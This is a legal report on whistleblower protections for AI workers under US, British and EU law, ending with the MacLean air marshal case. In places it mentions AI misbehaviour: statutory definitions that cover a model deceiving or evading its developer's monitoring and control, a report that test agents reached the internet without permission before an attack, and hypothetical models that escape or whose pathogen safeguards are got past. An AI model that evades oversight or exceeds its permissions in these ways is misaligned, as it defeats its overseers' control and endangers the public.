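Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any statute or regulation. The employee may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and may testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The law also protects an employee whom the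 employer suspects of having reported something or of being about to.

Like the federal immunity, section 1102.5 covers only violations of law. LawAI gives the example of a model that, with a little coaxing, gives extremely effective help to somebody making a biological weapon. If the company breaks no law by releasing the model, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who tells the government about it.

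Section 1102.5 also has an exception for an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". Suppose an employee gives the state's Attorney General a confidential design document that proves a crime. The federal immunity would defeat a trade secret lawsuit over the document, but section 1102.5, read literally, would not stop the company from firing her for handing it over. She would have kept her protection if she had described the crime without including the document.

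In this one case, American law treats a general account differently from the technical detail behind it, even when the employee is speaking to an official. The official therefore gets weaker evidence, and the employee must correctly judge what counts as a trade secret, a question on which lawyers disagree.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and for reporting what

California's legislature tried to address dangers that break no law in the whistleblower chapter of SB 53, in force since January 2026. The chapter applies to frontier developers, defined in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only companies publicly known to be above that line as of 26 January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also had the revenue to count as a large frontier developer.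 Larger models have probably brought in more companies since. But an employee may have to find out how much computing power her employer used to know whether the act applies to it, and that figure can itself be confidential.

The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", somebody responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Labor Code's *Labor Code section 1107* defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

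1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death, injury or loss of property;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

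LawAI points out that this definition could be broad. An engineer who works on information security is arguably covered because she helps prevent the theft of weights, and that reading might cover a substantial share of a developer's staff. A narrow reading would include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to choose between the two, probably in a case brought by someone the company has already fired. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

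A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses either a violation of the act's transparency rules or a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities that poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The second ground extends to lawful conduct.

For a risk to count as catastrophic, the harm must meet the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars and come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. LawAI notes that this definition excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, whatever its scale. It also excludes a model that kills hundreds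 of people in separate incidents.

The act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, cites the atomic tests in Nevada to show that such activity can do lasting harm to people's health. The exclusion matters more now that the large developers work for the armed forces.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard the threshold is to apply. An OpenAI employee who had seen test agents reach the internet without permission in May could have argued that the models were evading their developer's control. She would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that this posed a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The attack that followed was serious, but nobody has reported damage close to that scale. A company's lawyers would use that against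 her, although a foreseeable risk can be real even if the worst outcome never happens.

Employees who are not "covered" have a smaller right. They may report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5, which lets any employee report any breach of the law. This includes broken safety commitments, because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published safety framework and forbids it to make materially false statements about its compliance. For example, if a company's framework promises to isolate its models during dangerous tests, a research engineer with no safety duties could report a failure to do so. If the framework doesn't mention isolation, an equally dangerous test without it would give her nothing to report under section 1102.5.

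### The contract ban, the internal channel and the remedies

SB 53 also restricts NDAs that could block the reports it protects. Its central provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban on enforcement should cover agreements that employees signed before the act existed. Another clause forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making reports protected by section 1102.5, an older section that refers only to rules, regulations and policies, not contracts.

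Section 1107.1 has no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee who gives the Attorney General a full technical account seems to keep her protection from dismissal. This may be the section's most useful difference from section 1102.5, though none of the critics discussed below credits the drafters for it.

Large frontier developers must also set up a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report these dangers anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for answering safety concerns, but the statute sets one for the most serious concerns.

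LawAI found that under SB 53 an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal reporting process, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore report through the official channel, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punishes her. Companies can probably work out who reported what, especially if few people may use the channel, and the act does not explicitly forbid them to try.

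In court, the act favours the employee. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask the judge for an order stopping the retaliation during the case, and the judge must consider whether refusing would frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order.

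According to LawAI, the state can fine a company at most 10,000 dollars per violation for retaliation, compared with up to one million dollars for breaking the transparency rules. The smaller fine will hardly matter to a company with revenue above 500 million dollars. Employees can also sue for damages and may recover legal fees if they win. But Luskin criticizes the act for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and for allowing companies to send disputes to private arbitration.

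### Who is missing from the list of recipients

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to journalists, the public, universities or private safety groups. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. Nor does SB 53 protect an employee who consults an outside researcher about a flaw in a model's monitoring, though the researcher may understand it far better than anyone in a prosecutor's office.

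It is not entirely clear who may receive these disclosures. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and Luskin and LawAI both doubt that the term includes members of Congress, who are among the people an insider is most likely to approach. Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. It seems to mean California's, since the act requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature on employees' disclosures, and the U.S. Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

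The Attorney General may pass employees' reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish anonymised, aggregated figures each year about the reports received. A company's customers might learn from these figures that employees are worried, but not what that company's employees are worried about.

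It is also unclear what the Attorney General would do with a report of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects the employee who makes the report, but LawAI observes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

### The late changes to SB 53, and the case for them

Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, corporate officer or board member, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom that compared the versions. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, a few weeks before the bill passed, legislators narrowed the protection to employees in safety roles. The newsroom adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and LawAI notes that developers rely on contractors for work such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Contractors doing that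 work may be the first to see a dangerous result.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis dated 11 September, lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list excluded lawful federal activity, limited some critical safety incidents to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved.

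A covered employee may report a danger even if nobody has been hurt. The Public Press therefore overstates one of its criticisms when it reports that, unless employees can predict a catastrophe, they are protected only if a safety problem has already killed or injured somebody. Death and injury appear in the definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition determines who counts as a covered employee, not what such an employee may report.

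Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the newsroom that a whistleblower needs "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The legal standard is reasonable cause to believe, which is much weaker than proof. But her complaint describes the employee's position fairly well, because an engineer deciding whether to risk her job can't reliably tell whether a model that might help somebody poison a building could kill 30 people or 300. LawAI makes a similar point and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even a single person.

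Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defends the narrower text. He told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, a very large number might use them unfairly against the companies. He wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the companies' fear that insiders would reveal trade secrets or drag them into disputes. LawAI says that employees who work on serious incidents are probably the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. There is also a political argument for the narrower text, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, the year before, and another veto would have left insiders without the new protections.

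Protecting trade secrets is a much better reason to limit who may receive a report than to limit who may make one. Officials and managers are not competitors, and a contractor who reports in confidence to the Attorney General exposes no more of a company's secrets than an employee who makes the same report. Protecting contractors too would lead to more reports, some mistaken or malicious, and each would put sensitive material into another government file. But the legislature could have required secure handling instead of dropping contractors.

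Luskin thinks employees might sometimes do better without relying on SB 53. California's courts allow people to sue when an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy, and she considers this a significant right for AI employees that doesn't have the statute's high threshold. LawAI is more cautious, because even a lawyer often can't predict how a court will apply such a doctrine to new facts. An employee may win compensation under it after she has lost her job, but it gives her little assurance while she is deciding whether to speak.

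### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the other states

A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would remove many of these limits. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would let insiders report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let somebody, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

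The second half of that definition covers conduct that is dangerous but lawful, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. The person reporting needs only a reasonable belief. Employees and independent contractors qualify, whether current or former and whatever their job title.

Under the bill, an insider could report to a regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to act. The bill would therefore protect reports to Congress, which SB 53 leaves in doubt. Like SB 53, it omits journalists, private safety groups and the public.

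A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court and have a jury trial. Remedies would include reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration before she used them.

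The bill protects an insider from retaliation for a "lawful act" of providing information, but it does not mention trade secrets. Suppose she gives a senator a trade secret about a danger that breaks no law. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not apply, because she suspects no violation, so the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the bill did not protect it either. Adding a sentence that extends the trade secret immunity to reports of serious danger would fix this.

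The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. The official text of S. 1792 records nothing after that referral. The bill protects no one unless it becomes law, so an insider thinking of relying on it would need to check whether Congress has since passed it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates frontier developers, but the state will rely on its existing employment law to protect whistleblowers, the Public Press reports. That law protects employees who reasonably believe that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and LawAI says it also covers contractors. New York's law therefore covers more AI workers, and smaller dangers, than the statute California wrote specifically for them.

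Illinois also has a general whistleblower law with a low threshold. According to LawAI, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The law protects employees throughout the state, whatever an AI bill such as Illinois's SB 315 provides. Its reach is limited, however, because most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California.

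### One engineer and four listeners

Suppose an engineer in California works for a large frontier developer. Her team tests a new model's hacking skills on machines connected to the internet, with the monitoring switched off to save time. No law forbids this, and the company's published framework doesn't mention it. She believes the model could escape and attack other companies. Her best evidence is a document describing the test system, which is a trade secret.

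| Whom she tells | If she is a covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe | If her job or the danger falls short of that |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | SB 53 protects her | Neither California statute protects her |
| The state Attorney General | SB 53 protects her job, but a trade secret claim is possible | Neither California statute protects her |
| A United States senator's office | Uncertain | Neither California statute protects her |
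| A reporter | No protection | No protection |

The **manager** discloses no trade secret outside the company, so retaliation is the only legal issue. If SB 53 doesn't apply, she has to rely on company policy or persuade a court that firing her violated public policy. Rechecking the published framework would be worthwhile, because if it contains a promise to monitor such tests, the company has broken the law, and section 1102.5 protects her even if she has no safety duties.

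She can give the **Attorney General** her full account. Under SB 53, the company may not fire her or enforce an NDA to prevent the report. Handing over the document is riskier. The federal immunity does not apply because she suspects no violation of law, and California cannot cancel a claim under federal trade secret law. A court might well treat a trade secret lawsuit against her as retaliation, or refuse to penalise a confidential report to a public official, but neither statute says whether it should. The cautious course is to describe the test in her own words and leave the document out. Read strictly, the immunity's requirement of a suspected violation could leave her exposed even when she shows the document to her own lawyer.

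If an insider goes to a U.S. senator's office, SB 53 protects her only if a court would call a member of Congress a "federal authority". S. 1792 would protect her if Congress enacted it. Until then, she could go first to the Attorney General, who may forward her report to the federal government. A state senator is plainly not a federal authority, and SB 53 does not protect her if she tells one directly.

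No statute discussed here protects her for telling the reporter about the test. California Labor Code § 232.5, which protects disclosures about working conditions, doesn't limit who may receive them, but a test of a model's hacking skills is hardly a working condition. The company may fire her and sue under her NDA. Leaving out the technical details would spare her a trade secret claim and the public a possible hazard, but it would not save her job. A covered employee has more protection from dismissal if she reports every detail of the test to the Attorney General than if she gives a newspaper a brief account without the technical details.

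## When do British and European laws protect going public?

British and European Union law can protect an insider who goes to a newspaper, unlike the federal trade secret immunity, the SEC's rule and California's SB 53. Both the British and EU systems protect reports to the employer or a regulator on easier terms.

### The British ladder

The British rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added in 1998. The first conditions are that the worker discloses information and reasonably believes both that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing. The list includes crimes, breaches of any legal obligation, danger to any individual's health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. The government's guidance *Whistleblowing*, published in April 2026, also lists sexual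 harassment.

Danger to health or safety counts even if the employer has broken no law. Danger to one person is enough, which is a far lower threshold than the one in SB 53. The reported failure can happen abroad, under another country's law, so a researcher in London can report a reckless test in California. Agency staff and some contractors count as workers too.

The remaining conditions depend on who receives the information, and they get stricter as the audience widens.

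| Whom the worker tells | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or someone else responsible for the failure | None |
| A lawyer, while taking legal advice | None |
| A "prescribed person", usually a regulator that the government has named for the purpose | She reasonably believes that the failure is within that body's remit and that what she says is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press | She reasonably believes that what she says is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, meets one of three extra conditions, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances |
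| Anyone else, about an exceptionally serious failure | The same, but the seriousness of the failure replaces the three extra conditions |

For an ordinary public disclosure under section 43G, the worker must meet at least one of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells the employer or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the failure, and she reasonably believes that someone is likely to conceal or destroy the evidence if she tells her employer.
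- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

The third condition sets no waiting period. A worker meets it even if she reported only yesterday, or if her manager has replied that he considered her warning and disagrees. But an employment tribunal, the court that hears such disputes, must still decide whether going public was reasonable. It considers who received the disclosure, how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing, and what the employer had done or might reasonably have been expected to do about the earlier report. It also considers whether the worker followed any reporting procedure the employer had authorised. The "Right to Warn" letter left open who decides whether the internal process has failed. Here the decision belongs to a tribunal independent of the insider and the company, but it comes only after the insider has gone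 public.

### Exceptionally serious failures

Section 43H lets a worker go straight to the public about an "exceptionally serious" failure. It doesn't require her to have told her employer first, or to fear punishment or the loss of evidence. She must still reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, not seek personal gain, and act reasonably, especially in choosing whom to tell.

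The Act doesn't define "exceptionally serious", and the government's guidance leaves the question to tribunals and courts, case by case. Northern Ireland has a parallel rule, and *Dismissing employees*, official guidance there, treats seriousness as a matter of fact, so a worker's reasonable belief is not enough. On that reading, a worker who is reasonably mistaken about the facts can keep her protection, but she can lose it under this section if she misjudges how serious they are, even reasonably.

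The "exceptionally serious" test is hard to apply to AI, where people often learn how serious a failure was from what happens next. An insider who had told a newspaper in May 2026 about the unpermitted internet access at OpenAI would have had trouble meeting it. Meeting it would have been much easier after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Section 43G would have been the safer route, and a written report to her manager would have made it available.

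### Why section 43J voids some contract terms

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" the worker from making a protected disclosure. Otherwise, employers could put a waiver of that right in every contract. The section covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, so a company can't pay a departing worker to give up the right.

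Section 43J voids Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism only "in so far as" it would block a protected disclosure. A former researcher who says only that a military contract is immoral discloses no information about wrongdoing, so they would need some other argument against the ban.

Section 43J also does not give immunity from every lawsuit. It deals with agreements, and Part IVA has no equivalent of the American immunity from trade secret claims. A company could try to sue under the general law of confidence, which applies even without a contract. English courts accept a public interest defence to such claims, but the researcher would have to argue it.

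### Does any British regulator cover frontier AI?

The government names prescribed persons by order and assigns particular matters to each. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2023* (2023) made Ofcom, the communications regulator, a prescribed person for services regulated under the Online Safety Act. That might cover some harms from a chatbot the public uses, but it seems unlikely to cover a dangerous test inside a laboratory.

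The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the most serious risks from AI, would understand such a test much better. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. In reply, the minister stressed the institute's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In February 2026 a minister told a committee of MPs that the government was working to mitigate AI risks "primarily at the point of use", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The government was still leaving AI risks to each sector's regulators in June 2026, according to a Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

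A frontier developer can create a serious danger while training and testing a model, well before anyone uses it. No prescribed person appears to oversee that work as such, though data protection or workplace safety regulators might cover part of it. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but only for matters that the order assigns to another body. An insider would need to check the current list, because the government can amend it.

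Unless the government has prescribed the AI Security Institute, an insider who takes a confidential report there must meet the same conditions for a wider disclosure as if she told a newspaper, though she would find it easier to show that her choice of recipient was reasonable.

The lack of a regulator for frontier AI can also make it easier to go public. A worker who fears a cover-up can use the condition about lost evidence, which applies only where no prescribed person covers the failure. If Parliament created a regulator and the government prescribed it, she would have to take that fear to the regulator or find another ground for speaking to the press.

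### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (EUR-Lex, 2019) sets minimum protections that each member state had to write into its own law by 17 December 2021. The United Kingdom had left the EU by then, so it never had to adopt them.

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, public health, privacy and network security. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules. The Directive is narrower here than British law because it doesn't cover dangers that involve no such breach. But it covers more people, including contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees, former staff and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation.

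Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within a further three months. The Directive encourages people to use this channel first but doesn't require it. An insider may go straight to a national authority, which normally has three months to respond, or up to six in justified cases.

Article 15 protects disclosure to the public in two situations. In one, the insider has reported to the authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit. In the other, she can skip the earlier steps because she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

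- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- Reporting to the authority would carry a risk of retaliation, or the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because, for instance, someone may destroy the evidence or the authority may be colluding with the offender.

The emergency route requires only reasonable grounds for believing there is a danger, so an insider who turns out to be wrong can keep her protection. Article 15 also has no general test of whether going public was reasonable, and no rule against personal gain. An insider who can identify a breach of EU law can therefore predict more reliably than under the British Act whether she will be protected.

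### Trade secrets and classified information

The Directive overrides confidentiality far more than American law does. Under Article 21, an insider who meets the Directive's conditions doesn't break any restriction on disclosure and can't be liable for revealing trade secrets, even in a public statement. Article 24 stops employers from removing these rights by contract, including through an arbitration agreement. If the insider suffers a detriment after reporting, the employer has to prove that it had proper grounds for its actions.

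The Directive protects an insider only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was "necessary for revealing a breach". If a developer falsely tells a regulator that it has tested a model's safeguards, the insider may need to publish the test schedule, or an email cancelling the tests. She doesn't need to publish the recipe for training the model, and the Directive wouldn't protect her if she did.

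This rule depends on the content of the disclosure, and it comes closer than anything in the American or British statutes to separating a warning from the technical detail behind it. But the test is whether the information is relevant to the breach, so a dangerous detail can pass if it proves the breach, while a harmless trade secret can fail because it is irrelevant.

Article 16 also restricts the authority that receives trade secrets, which may not use or disclose them beyond what is necessary to follow up the report. An insider who is unsure what is necessary can therefore more safely give the whole file to the authority than publish it.

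Article 3 of the Directive leaves national and EU rules on classified information in force. This exception covers secrets that a government has classified, so a company can't invoke it by stamping a document "confidential". It could still matter to staff at developers that work for armed forces or intelligence agencies. If a government classified the results of a weapons test on a model, an insider couldn't rely on the Directive to publish them. British law has a similar effect, since section 43B denies protection to anyone who commits an offence by making the disclosure, for example by breaking the Official Secrets Act.

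### Infringements of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Article 87 of the Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This protection took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Directive protected reports about AI only if they also concerned a field it already covered, such as product safety or information security (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

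The Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, doesn't change Article 87 of the AI Act or the date it starts to apply, as the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It did postpone most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027 or August 2028, and an insider can hardly report an infringement of a duty that doesn't yet apply. The delay matters less to people at frontier developers, because the duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

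A bigger obstacle for them is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company could therefore argue that a frightening laboratory result involved no infringement, and that the Directive does not protect an employee who publishes it. The British Act would at least let her argue that the test endangered somebody's health or safety.

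The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces many of these rules. When a developer builds a product on its own general-purpose model, the office can now copy the company's records, question its staff and order it to keep documents. An order to keep documents could help an insider who fears a cover-up. But the office can enter premises only inside the EU, and much of the evidence about frontier models is in California or London.

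### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). People can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of an AI system that the office supervises. According to Pingen, that includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

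Insiders can write to the AI Office in any official EU language and attach documents. The office invites reports of violations of the AI Act, but Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* reports that the tool also accepts concerns about a company's internal governance and other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. The Directive does not protect all of these reports, so an insider who reports a danger that breaches no EU law can be left without protection if her employer identifies her.

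Anonymity is meant to reduce that risk. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which a person can follow the progress of a report and answer questions without giving a name. Pingen adds that the office uses certified encryption and limits which staff can see reports. An insider could still be identified if the report contains a fact that only a few people at the company know. The office should confirm receipt within seven working days, state within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

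No official figures on the tool's use appear to be public, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether insiders trust it or whether their reports have led to any action.

### A London researcher who expects the regulator to be too late

Suppose a safety researcher in London finds a series of questions that gets past the safeguards of a model her company has released, so that the model gives expert help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Her managers have deleted the result from a report they are preparing for the AI Office. She thinks the office will take months to act and that somebody else could find the same questions next week.

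Under British law she can make a good case for going public. She has information about a danger to health and its deliberate concealment. If she has already raised it with her managers, she meets one of the conditions in section 43G. If she hasn't, she can rely on the likely loss of evidence, unless a tribunal decides that the failure fell within some prescribed person's remit. Her belief that the regulator will be slow would help to show that she acted reasonably, though it is not a separate condition. She can also invoke section 43H, which covers exceptionally serious failures. Help with a pathogen that could kill many people is about as strong an example as AI is likely to produce.

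She could also send everything to the AI Office through its tool. But if her employer then dismissed her in London, a British tribunal would judge the report under British law, probably as a wider disclosure. To be protected, she would have to meet much the same conditions as if she had given an interview to a newspaper, although her choice of a specialist regulator would be much easier to defend.

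A colleague in the company's Paris office would rely on French law implementing the Directive. Article 87 of the AI Act would help him if hiding the result infringed the Act, which is likely if the company owed the AI Office that information. The AI Office's deadlines run to three or six months, but he could go public sooner if he has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent. He could also argue that, because of the concealment, the AI Office is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. Delay alone would be a weaker reason, because Article 15 of the Directive already sets how long he is normally expected to wait.

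Both can publish that the safeguard fails, that the failure involves help with a pathogen, when the company learned of it, and that managers removed the result. They can probably also publish an email that proves the deletion. Disclosing this creates an attention hazard, because people with bad intentions learn that the model is worth attacking, but neither law requires either person to stay silent for that reason.

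In Paris, the colleague would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that publishing the questions was necessary to reveal the breach. He probably couldn't, because the email already proves the concealment. In London, no provision requires the researcher to leave the questions out, unless publishing them would itself be a crime. But a tribunal deciding whether her disclosure was reasonable could well hold it against her that she gave the public a working method. If she put the warning and the questions in the same post, she might lose protection for the warning too.

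Suppose the company then denies everything and calls the email a forgery. The transcript of the model's answers might be the only convincing proof left, so the colleague in Paris would have a much better argument that publishing it was necessary, even though publication would be just as dangerous as before. Neither law requires them to find a safer way to prove the point, such as showing the transcript in confidence to a biosecurity expert who could vouch for it publicly. The researcher in London has more reason to try that first, since a tribunal might ask why she hadn't.

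## How have other hazardous fields separated warnings from dangerous details?

Under British and European law, an insider who goes public must decide for herself which details to leave out, and a court reviews her decision only afterwards. Government security, nuclear power, biology and software all faced this problem before AI did. Each has tried to settle in advance who decides what stays secret, and for how long.

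### The air marshal's text message

Section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives federal employees a right that most AI insiders lack. An agency may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The section doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure, so it can protect an employee who talks to a reporter. It doesn't cover disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" or information that an executive order keeps secret for the sake of national defence or foreign affairs, which in practice means classified information.

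Robert MacLean's case depended on those last four words. In July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security warned that al Qaeda might hijack passenger planes before the end of the summer. The department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects air travel, briefed all its air marshals, the officers who ride on flights to stop hijackers. A few days later it sent marshals in Las Vegas a text message cancelling all overnight missions until early August.

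MacLean thought this was dangerous, and illegal because a federal statute required marshals on high-risk flights and gave priority to long nonstop ones. His supervisor told him the TSA wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, where an agent said nothing could be done. So he told a reporter at MSNBC, which published a story that marshals would no longer cover cross-country or international flights. Members of Congress objected, and the TSA put the marshals back within 24 hours.

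This account comes from Chief Justice Roberts's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Department of Homeland Security v. Robert J. MacLean* (2015). The Ninth Circuit had described the ending differently in *MacLean v. Homeland* (2008), writing that the Air Marshal Service later said that its director had made no final decision and that no missions had been cancelled.

The TSA didn't know who had talked until 2004, when MacLean appeared on television in disguise to criticise the marshals' dress code and colleagues recognised his voice. During the investigation he admitted that he had also disclosed the text message. In April 2006 the TSA fired him for revealing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified facts that could endanger transport if disclosed. Under the regulations in force in 2003, the category included details of air marshals' deployments and missions.

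Yet the agency had sent the message unencrypted and without that label, according to Justia's *MacLean v. Dep't of Homeland Sec* (2013). It formally declared the contents sensitive on 31 August 2006, three years after the disclosure and four months after firing MacLean. The Ninth Circuit upheld this order, reasoning that the 2003 regulations made such facts sensitive even if nobody had marked them. MacLean said he hadn't known the information was sensitive, but an administrative judge did not believe him. The rule still required employees to recognise a restricted fact without a label, as a broad NDA requires of an AI insider.

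MacLean won in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two, as SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* records. Roberts reached the result in two steps:

1. A regulation is not a "law" in the sense of the exception. Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in section 2302, once in the very sentence that contains the exception, but it wrote only "law" in the exception itself. If a regulation were enough, an agency could escape the whistleblower statute by issuing one that forbade whistleblowing.
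2. The statute behind the regulation did not prohibit the disclosure either. It told the TSA to issue rules against disclosures that the agency decided would harm transport security, so the ban came from the agency's own judgement.

For the second step, Roberts used the Justice Department's (2014) argument that employees could raise concerns publicly without revealing anything sensitive. A marshal could tell the media that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as he did not specify which flights. Roberts replied that this "fine-grained distinction" came from the agency's discretion and appeared nowhere in the statute, though he did not say it was a bad distinction.

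The distinction probably would not have worked well here. The published story, as Roberts quotes it, named two broad kinds of flight rather than specific flights, but that might be all a hijacker looking for an unguarded plane needs to know. A vaguer story would have been safer, but it might not have moved Congress to act within a day. The danger was limited mainly because the TSA could fix the problem quickly.

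Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed in her dissent (published by FindLaw) that a regulation is not a law. But the statute said that the TSA "shall" prohibit harmful disclosures, so in her view Congress had imposed the ban and left the agency only to identify what it covered. Congress can't list every dangerous document in advance. She noted that Congress could reverse the result by changing a few words, but said that until then the ruling left decisions about disclosure "completely to the whims of individual employees".

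The government had made a similar practical argument. The TSA had about 60,000 employees, and most of them did not know why it had chosen a particular measure. The Justice Department imagined an employee who disagreed with the criteria for screening passengers and published them. The TSA would have to replace the criteria, travellers could exploit the weakness until it did, and the employee could then publish the new ones. The legal threshold for "danger" was not very high either, since the board that hears federal employment cases had protected a complaint about moving the posts that mark out an airport queue. Roberts called such concerns legitimate but said that addressing them was up to Congress or the President.

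After the victory, MacLean had to wait until November 2015 for an administrative judge to order the department to reinstate him with back pay, according to Government Executive's *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins Job Restoration With Back Pay* (2015). In March 2019 the TSA fired him again, this time for alleged misconduct that included crude posts about colleagues in an online forum. Government Executive's *TSA Air Marshal Whistleblower Fired for Second Time* (2019) reports that he called the firing retaliation and that the TSA said it does not retaliate.

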